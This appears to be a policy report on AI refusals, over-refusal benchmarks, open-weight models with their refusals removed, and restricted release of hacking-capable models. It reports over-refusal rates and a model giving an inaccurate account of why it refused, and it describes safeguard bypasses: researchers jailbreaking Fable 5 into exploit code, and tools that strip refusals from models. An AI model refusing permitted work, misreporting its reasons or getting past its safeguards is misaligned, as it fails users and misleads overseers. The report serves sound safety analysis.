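| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Overview with a borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a flat refusal gets little. But because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, an answer with a minor breach can get a higher reward than a fully safe one if it is sufficiently more helpful, as in the last row. How well the training works therefore depends on how much borderline content lowers the safety score.

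OpenAI also changed its underlying rules on wrongdoing. They used to depend on whether the user was seeking instructions, but now depend on whether the response would make it materially easier to cause harm. A model may therefore give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, but not practical guidance. If the user states a harmful intention, the model should refuse even the overview.

Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions on about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users, generating four responses per request from each model. They compared two experimental models meant to differ only in their safety training, and o3 with GPT-5. In the experimental models, safe completions made responses to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Across the tests, models trained with safe completions were more helpful, and their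 remaining failures were less severe.

The controlled comparison is good evidence that the training itself made a difference, although OpenAI was testing its own method against its own policy. The helpfulness result is harder to interpret because it averages only the responses that passed the safety check, and the two models may have passed it on different requests. The tests graded each response separately and did not track whether users retried, left, or combined several partial answers into something more dangerous.

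### The 2026 Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's earlier announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described a section called "Stay in bounds" that was meant to contain every reason for a model to refuse. The version of 29 October 2026 instead starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

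OpenAI's updated Model Spec keeps most of its fixed restrictions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm still includes respecting firm safety boundaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged and the order of authority essentially the same. The new text has more on reading a request in context, asking for clarification and offering safer alternatives, so it extends the approach behind safe completions more than it loosens the rules.

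Giving models more room for judgment could reduce needless refusals, but it could also make refusals harder to predict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) checked five OpenAI models against an earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, using scenarios that forced a choice between two reasonable values. All five failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of those on which they strongly disagreed. The three AI models that did the checking agreed with each other only about 70% of the time. If capable models read the same rules differently, users will have trouble knowing in advance what the rules allow.

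### Does partial help reduce displacement?

Partial help should make people with legitimate aims less likely to switch to another chatbot. A student who wants to know how a type of attack works may need only an overview, and would then have no reason to look elsewhere. Fewer such people would learn where to find permissive tools.

It could also make some workarounds less rewarding. A person who disguises the purpose of a request may get everything from a model that checks only the apparent purpose, but should get only the overview from one that checks the content of its own answer. In terms of Dey and colleagues' model of office rules, this lowers the benefit of circumvention, so fewer people should attempt it.

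Someone who needs the withheld detail still has the same reason to look elsewhere. A partial answer may even help them search by giving them the right vocabulary or ruling out a mistaken approach. It may also keep them using a service whose provider can monitor them, which would be useful if the provider acts on what it sees.

Kireyev offers limited evidence on which effect is larger. With the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced the share of users who continued by 16.6 percentage points, and long refusals reduced it by 9.6. Longer refusals may have kept more people in the conversation because they were more useful, or the model may have written them in response to different kinds of request. And since most people who continue are trying again, the smaller drop could reflect more attempts to get past the restriction rather than more satisfied users.

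A proper test would randomly give people either a flat refusal or a safe partial answer to the same dual-use request, then record whether they retried, stopped or used another tool. None of the studies described here did this, so the safest conclusion for now is that partial help lowers the burden on legitimate users, but its effect on determined misusers is unknown.

Partial help may only make the restriction less visible. After a flat refusal, people at least know that something is missing. If a model leaves out a detail without saying so, a user may rely on an incomplete answer, and a researcher may count it as complete. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), for instance, identifies refusals partly by searching responses for typical phrases. That method suits the paper's task, in which the model only has to repeat a text, but it would miss an unstated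 omission in an ordinary answer.

Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this, because an explanation can make a refusal more acceptable and still be wrong. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review decisions about online content, tested whether models would criticise political leaders. One model cited its policies when it declined to write a critical flyer about some leaders, then wrote one about Donald Trump and King Charles III without mentioning any such policy. The Board warns that a model's account of its own behaviour is unreliable, even when it sounds confident.

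Models still usually refuse plainly harmful requests outright. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 200 such requests. The models complied fully in 17% of cases and partially in 4%. Most refusals were explicit and gave the request itself as the reason, although models often suggested something safer. The study counts a response that offers only a safe alternative as non-compliance, so the 4% understates how often users received some help.

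### What over-refusal tests show

A test for needless refusals should also check whether a model refuses what it should, because a model that answers everything never refuses needlessly. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biological research requests, ranging from harmless to dual-use, and added 15 requests that a model ought to refuse. In May 2026, the models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same research requests. Three of them failed to refuse even the added requests.

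The project's public ranking combines the two errors in a score known as Youden's J:

J = share of dangerous requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses every dangerous request and no harmless ones scores 1, and one that refuses both equally often scores 0. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, refused 91% of the harmless requests and practically all the dangerous ones, so it scored 0.09. Amazon's Nova Pro also scored 0.09, but it refused none of the harmless requests and only about 9% of the dangerous ones. Neither model separated the two groups well, yet a ranking by refusal rate alone would place them at opposite ends. The score counts only strict refusals, so a model that answers a dangerous request with safe general information may score lower.

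*RefusalBench* found no clear relationship between a model's country and its refusal rate. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 95% of the research requests, while DeepSeek V3.2, also Chinese, refused about 1%. These results do not fit the simple contrast between restrictive American models and permissive Chinese ones that David Sacks relied on in his argument after the Hugging Face incident.

The provider mattered much more. The odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high through Anthropic's service, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 78. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals carried the same safety code, which suggests that they came from the service around the model rather than the model's training. A provider could therefore correct many of them by adjusting a filter, without retraining the model.

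When one of these models refuses a biologist's legitimate question, the biologist will often just try another model. Someone with a harmful aim will often do the same unless the permissive models give worse answers, and refusal rates don't measure answer quality.

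## Open-weight models with their refusals removed

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user can switch to a model that rarely refuses. People have altered many open-weight models to behave this way, and the altered versions are often free to download and small enough to run on a home computer. That makes them an obvious alternative for people with harmful aims, provided the models are good enough for the task.

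### Counting the altered models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words that often signal missing safeguards, such as "uncensored". By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts. Most of the repositories held a single model, and in total the 8,608 had been downloaded at least 43.1 million times. The number of altered models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth had slowed by summer 2025. Hugging Face publishes download counts only for the past month and for all time, so Sokhansanj could not trace how downloads grew.

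These models were a small part of the more than two million on the site at the time. One ordinary small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had 38.4 million downloads on its own. The count is approximate. The search terms included "role-play", so they probably matched some models built for writing fiction, and they would have missed any altered model whose description used none of the terms.

More recent reporting suggests the supply has kept growing. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of that growth may come from people switching from older methods, and the figure isn't comparable with Sokhansanj's, which covered every method.

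In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and the top 20 supplied 85.8%. This concentration resembles the crime hot spots that police target, and a hosting site could remove much of the supply by acting against a handful of users. But copies are easy to post elsewhere, and the creator of one popular tool for altering models told NPR of plans to keep the tool available if hosting sites take down the altered models.

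### What they will answer

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and violence. Nearly all were plain requests, with no attempt to trick the model. GPT-5 judged whether each response complied at least partly, and its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300 responses. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as phishing scripts, rose from almost zero to more than 75%.

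Some altered models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models several times larger. But the test measured only whether a model complied, so confident, useless advice on committing fraud would have counted as compliance. About 3% of the altered models' responses were errors or nonsense, so the models still worked, but that does not show that their advice was any good.

The difference of about 61 percentage points also comes from an unmatched comparison, which used only five unaltered models to represent the originals of all 20 altered ones. One of those five complied with 39% of the requests. Better matching would still be unlikely to remove such a large difference.

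### Who uses them, and why

Because these models run on private computers, the evidence about their users is mostly anecdotal. NPR found accounts on X that described using altered models to make pornography, and a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with one. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get past a model's safeguards, and another user recommended a tool for altering models. This clearly illustrates the displacement argument, but it is only one exchange. Security researchers also use altered models for legitimate work, and police may use them to simulate terrorist attacks.

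The download figures do not show how many people switched because a chatbot had refused them. The same person may download a model repeatedly, for instance whenever they rent a new machine. People also run their own models to keep medical or business data private, to save money, or out of curiosity. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and trailed it by three index points.

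Some evidence suggests that the supply of new open-weight models matters at least as much as frustration with refusals. In Sokhansanj's data, the number of altered models jumped after developers released major new open-weight models, and growth slowed when fewer notable ones appeared. Quality alone does not explain demand. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, scored 56.2% on a standard software engineering test in an evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compared with 42.6% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and 25.4% for DeepSeek R1. But in its first month it had a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in the same period, and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss.

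Researchers could separate these motives by comparing downloads of altered models with downloads of the originals. Both versions are equally private and cost the same to run, so a change in privacy concerns or prices should affect both. Suppose a large AI company tightens its refusals, and weekly downloads then rise from 100,000 to 130,000 for altered models and from 1 million to 1.1 million for the originals. If downloads of altered models had also grown by 10%, they would have reached 110,000. The other 20,000 downloads a week would be evidence that the tighter refusals led people to seek out altered models, although publicity about the change could have the same effect.

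Hugging Face would have to provide the weekly download counts. Even then, researchers would know only how many extra downloads there were, not how people used the models. Researchers could record what volunteers do across all their AI tools after a refusal, but people planning crimes are unlikely to volunteer. Police could help by recording which model a suspect used and whether another model had refused first.

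### How far open models trail closed ones

Most altered models are much weaker than the leading chatbots. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good gaming computer. Kimi K3, by comparison, has 2.8 trillion, about 350 times as many. A hosting company could run a large altered model for customers who lack the hardware, but in October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter.

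Published estimates of the gap between open and closed models compare the strongest of each. They therefore show the best substitute available to a well-equipped group, and understate the gap for someone with a laptop. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to compare models from different years on one scale. For each open model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score and counted the days between the two releases.

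Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337 on this index, while Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because it widens by a day each day until a better open model appears. Earlier open models in Raschka's examples were 71 to 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. These examples show no steady trend towards a smaller gap.

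Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps, especially for hacking. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks general capability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, applies a similar method to hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the hacking gap AISI measured in July has broadly held since.

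| Measurement | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General capability, best US open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
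| Barry | Hacking, best open model (GLM-5.3) | 6–7 months |

How far open models appear to lag depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results may be closer to what users experience. The gap in hacking ability also grows with the length of the task. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that AISI found a slightly longer gap in simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack, than on 70 narrower tests.

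A gap in months also has to be converted into a difference in capability. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every D months, a lag of L months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of:

ratio = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. By these estimates, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the task length of closed models doubled every three months, the same lag would mean a ratio of about 2.8. The difference in capability can therefore grow even if the lag stays the same. Mozilla also found that the task length of open models was doubling every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models, which would shorten the lag if it continued.

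The gap between open and closed models may depend partly on how well closed developers protect their models. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If such copying helps open models catch up, restrictions that prevent it would make closed models' refusals more effective, because the open models people could use instead would be less capable.

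### When a weaker substitute still prevents harm

A refusal can reduce harm even if everyone it blocks moves to another model. Suppose the people it blocks would succeed in causing harm with probability c using the closed model, s using the substitute, and n with no AI at all. If a share m of them move to the substitute and the rest carry on without AI, the harm prevented per person is:

harm prevented = c − [m × s + (1 − m) × n]

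If everyone moves to the substitute, m is 1 and the result is c − s, which is positive whenever the substitute is worse for the task. The table applies the formula to 100 people who are refused and two invented tasks.

| Task | Succeed with closed model | Succeed with substitute | Succeed without AI | Prevented if half move | Prevented if all move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 10 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
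| Easy | 50 | 49 | 40 | 5.5 | 1 |

The capability gap protects people mainly against misuse that requires difficult tasks. A small altered model may write a scam message about as well as the best chatbot, so a chatbot's refusal prevents little if the scammer switches to it. The gap matters more for an attack on a company network. In a joint British and American test, reported by TechInformed, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated attack, while the leading US models completed 28.5. The testers still judged K3 capable of attacking small, poorly defended business systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

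The formula assumes that people make the same number of attempts with either tool. Someone who tries twice with a 6% chance each time has a higher chance of succeeding at least once (about 11.6%) than someone who tries once with a 10% chance. A provider might close a user's account after the first attempt, but nobody monitors a model on a private machine. A weaker substitute could lead to more harm if it allows many more attempts.

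The gap between open and closed models determines how much harm a closed model's refusal can prevent, but the harm that remains depends on how capable the open model is in absolute terms. If both kinds of model improve while the gap stays at five months, open models could do by autumn what only closed models could do in the spring.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and filtered training data

Developers of open-weight models cannot rely on refusals after release, but they can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during this training, though nobody had set out to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security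 tasks in the later practice stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In its in-house test, a model tries to exploit recently disclosed flaws in widely used software, with three attempts at each task. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

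| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Without the cuts, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The effect looks larger in the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. That would matter more to an attacker who gets only a few attempts than to one who can keep trying.

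The effect was probably modest because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to improve. The released model scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. A model that can read a large program, find mistakes in it and test its own fixes already has much of the skill needed to exploit those mistakes. The cuts also applied only to the new training, so they could not remove what Kimi K3 had already learned.

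Filtering training data may work better where the danger lies in specific facts. NPR describes early research in which removing material on biological weapons made models less likely to give harmful information. A developer can leave out such material and lose little that ordinary users want, but removing everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what a model needs to program well.

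A filter of this kind has a clear advantage over a refusal, because removing a model's refusals does not give it knowledge it never acquired. But someone with the weights and enough computing power could train the model further on the missing material. Moonshot's comparison covers only the released model, so it does not show how much work this extra training would take.

Outside testing suggests that the filtered model is still good at hacking. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the institute's hardest one. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to selected defenders in June. About five months later, anyone with the right hardware could download a model that performed similarly in these tests. The restriction in Kimi's training data remained after release, but the rise in general capability outweighed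 it.

Maier reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing hacking ability beyond what was already available, rather than to make K3.1 Pro harmless. Maier says the company judged the model to be behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review.

By that standard, Kimi should be compared with the other models an attacker could download. DeepSeek's open model scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test. An unfiltered Kimi would have raised the best open score by 4.8 points, so on this test the filter withheld at most that much ability that attackers could not already get, about half of the 9.5 points it removed from Kimi.

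Z.ai, which made the model that Hugging Face used to investigate its break-in, delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Such a delay loses much of its value if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

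## Limited release of the strongest hacking models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can give defenders access first and everyone else access later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that the company judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the plan. Eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, received the model, as did more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and said it had no plans to make the model generally available. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, and wanted defenders to repair as much software as possible before attackers gained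 those capabilities.

Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. The maintainers repaired both. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by June. Anthropic was by then adding about 150 organisations.

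Glasswing chose users by the software they were responsible for. A repair to Linux or a web browser protects everyone who installs it, including people who could never have obtained the model, so the project could make software harder to attack as well as restrict access to the model. But defenders outside the chosen group had no systematic way to apply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access, and that Anthropic had given no timeline for a formal programme.

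### How large the jump was

The case for restricting Mythos Preview depends on how far it exceeded what attackers could already use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed the model's skill at finding flaws separately from its skill at developing exploits for them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, mostly of exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, in a field already advancing rapidly.

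The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The increase could reflect a better model or much more spending on the search, since Glasswing came with so many free credits. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

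Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That still helps defenders, because people have to check every report. But if the model improved most at exploiting flaws, a developer could allow its use for much of the defensive work and withhold mainly its help with exploits. Anthropic moved in that direction later in the year.

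### Sorting requests

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with classifiers that sorted requests rather than users and sent many security questions to Opus 4.8. In July Anthropic published the four categories the classifiers were meant to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system), exploit development | Block |
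| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, incident response, analysis of malware | Allow |

The line between the middle two categories depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that no widely available model could find, and considered it beneficial to let the model find the rest. As other models improve, answering the same request becomes less dangerous because users can more easily get the same help elsewhere.

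The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A defender whose request is blocked sees a notice and gets an answer from Opus 4.8. An attacker whom the classifiers miss gets the stronger model, but Anthropic required records of all traffic to be kept for 30 days so that it could look for misuse spread over many requests. Before launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

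According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US export order that took Fable 5 offline three days after its launch was prompted by Amazon researchers getting past the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could produce the demonstration.

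By Anthropic's own standard, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others could check. It still trained a stricter classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. If Anthropic's tests are right, this put a lasting burden on defenders to close a gap that attackers had little reason to use.

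### Sorting people

A classifier has only the request to go on, and the same request may come from a security tester or a thief. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore also verify who is asking. OpenAI was already vetting security researchers and organisations by June, according to Axios. ICAEW, a British accountancy body, reports that OpenAI has given a specialist model called GPT-5.5 Cyber to organisations including UK banks. OpenAI approved Hugging Face for access only after the July break-in, too late to help with that investigation.

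Anthropic's scheme has had three tiers since October, and Glasswing members are moving into the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the conditions.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
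| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

An applicant whom Anthropic turns down keeps access to the general models and can reapply after seven days. Someone who qualifies only for a lower tier gets access to that tier while the review continues. These consequences are mild for a company planning next quarter's security tests but more serious for one under attack, when even two days is a long wait.

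The rules deliberately exclude some skilled people. An independent researcher can obtain Defense Access but not Red Team Access, however good their record. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work. These requirements are reasonable signs of honesty, but they also favour larger, older firms, and a well-funded criminal group could fake some of them. If an attacker gets in, Anthropic can monitor the account and withdraw access. In every tier, it prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

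### The cost to defenders

Complaints began within a day of Fable 5's release. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, said the model rejected anything remotely related to security, even a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*). Rob T. Lee of SANS told CSO that routine incident response and basic forensic work went to Opus 4.8 in initial testing. In July, Anthropic listed incident response as a benign use, so what Lee saw was probably a misclassification rather than the intended policy.

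Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, wrote in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models. Jeff Crume, an engineer at IBM, objects less strongly and regards safeguards that may slow the work as part of the job.

Anthropic's classifiers interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that figure does not show how often they interrupt security work. If security work made up 4% of sessions, the classifiers could interrupt every one of those sessions and no others, and the average would still be below 5%. As of September, Anthropic charged for some blocked requests in the areas where its false-positive rates were lowest. These included biology and attempts to copy a model, but not cybersecurity, which suggests that false positives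 were more common there.

In September Anthropic loosened the safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says the new version is allowed to find software flaws but not to write exploits for them, and that penetration testing requests still go to weaker models. Users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security classifiers. Part of that reduction came from allowing work that the old rules often blocked, so the figure does not measure how much better the classifiers had become at telling defenders from attackers.

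Some customers had already begun to look elsewhere. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, said users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interruptions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). His company gains when customers spread their work over several models, but his remark fits the complaints. It is also direct evidence that legitimate users are moving, and similar evidence about attackers is harder to find.

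### The rise in attacks since September

On 24 November, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). They said attackers were using software designed for authorised security testing, in which AI agents search for weaknesses, and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to a model's API, the connection through which software uses the model. The effects on victims ranged from outages to the takeover of their systems.

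The officials said none of the weaknesses was new. They credited the tools with speed, thoroughness and low cost (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks were also noisy and so easier to detect, though later tools may be quieter. The FBI had already warned that criminals and state-backed groups were using one of these tools, Artex, which was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October.

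Neither article gives the number of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown. Some of the rise may come from investigators looking harder for signs of AI. However, the security company CrowdStrike reports the same pattern in its own cases. Its analyst Eric Loui told a conference in November that CrowdStrike was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. He said older open models such as DeepSeek worked well enough for many of these groups. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave only basic instructions, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

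AI developers also publish reports on the misuse they detect. The law firm Mishcon de Reya analyzed Anthropic's first year of these reports and warns that attackers a company would once have dismissed as low-risk may now be considerably more dangerous. Each developer's reports cover only its own service, so they cannot show where blocked attackers went.

### Displacement, growth or leakage

Moussouris's argument implies that restrictions at American companies leave attackers largely unaffected, because attackers use other models. The NCSC's mention of open models fits that. But attackers never had general access to Mythos Preview, so restricting it took nothing away from them. There is therefore no period before the restriction from which to calculate a weighted displacement quotient. The relevant comparison is with what attackers would have done if Anthropic had released the model to everyone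 in April.

Stricter safeguards may have pushed some people who had used earlier Claude or GPT models to open models. The timing gives this little support, because Anthropic tightened its classifiers in June and July and loosened them in September, when the rise reported by the NCSC began. It does not rule this out, since attackers may have needed a few months to set up new tools. They may also have chosen open models simply because the models were cheap.

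Even if attackers turned to open models because of the restrictions, the substitutes seem to have been worse. Loui described older models, and the NCSC described noisy attacks on familiar weaknesses. Criminologists would call this benign displacement if the same people would otherwise have used Mythos to write new exploits. It would be less benign if cheap models let them attack many more targets.

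Other evidence also suggests that attacks would have grown anyway. Before Mythos, the NCSC judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known flaws and increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes. That forecast is very close to what its officials reported in November. Attackers were also exploiting software flaws more often in general. Mishcon de Reya cites Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which attackers got in through such flaws in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. Verizon's figure includes attacks without AI. Stronger open-weight models also came out during the summer, and their developers would probably have released them whatever Anthropic did with Mythos.

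Resale is a different kind of failure because the attacker gets the restricted company's own model. The NCSC officials named illegal resellers alongside open models, but the articles do not identify the models for sale. Someone who buys access to an ordinary Fable account avoids the identity and payment checks but is still subject to the classifiers. A verified account would be worth much more because Anthropic has relaxed the classifiers for it.

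Anthropic's conditions seem designed partly with this in mind. Members of the verification programme must replace their API keys, the codes that let software use an account, at least every seven days. From 15 December, even the lowest tier will ban long-lived keys and require a login method that resists phishing. API keys are random, unlike the passwords people choose, so an old key doesn't help anyone guess the next one, and a stolen key soon loses its resale value. Replacing keys cannot stop a dishonest member from passing on the model's answers.

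Growth that would have happened anyway is the best-supported of these explanations and is enough to account for what the NCSC described. Displacement and resale may each have added an unknown amount. The share due to each would be much easier to estimate if investigators recorded which model an attacker used, how they obtained it and what they tried first.

### What the delay bought

The strongest argument for restriction is that it gives defenders time to repair software. For Mythos, the delay was about seven months. Thirty weeks after the Glasswing announcement, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Epoch AI's trend also implied that leading models would otherwise have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November.

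How much a delay helps depends on how many dangerous flaws defenders find and how quickly organisations install the repairs. Suppose defenders find a share f of the flaws at the start of a delay of D months, and half of the remaining affected systems install the repairs every h months. The share of the original danger that remains when attackers catch up is then:

remaining danger = 1 − f × (1 − 2^(−D/h))

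The table uses a delay of seven months and invented values for the rest.

| Flaws found, f | Half repaired every 2 months | Half repaired every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 83% |
| 90% | 18% | 70% |

Finding 90% of the flaws instead of 50% cuts the remaining danger by two-thirds if repairs are quick, but by only about a sixth if they are slow. A model like Mythos mainly speeds up the search, so its benefit depends on quick repairs, which it does not make by itself.

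The evidence suggests that repair was the bottleneck. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, three security standards and training groups, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers could exploit flaws faster than defenders could repair them, according to CyberScoop. Glasswing's figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws is a count of discoveries, and Anthropic's announcement does not establish how many the partners had repaired.

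Customers used another Anthropic product, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. At that pace, 10,000 repairs would take about 14 weeks, roughly half of the seven months. The comparison is rough because the flaws differ in difficulty and writing a patch does not install it on every affected machine. Claude Security ran on Opus 4.8, which anyone could use, so those repairs did not depend on restricting Mythos.

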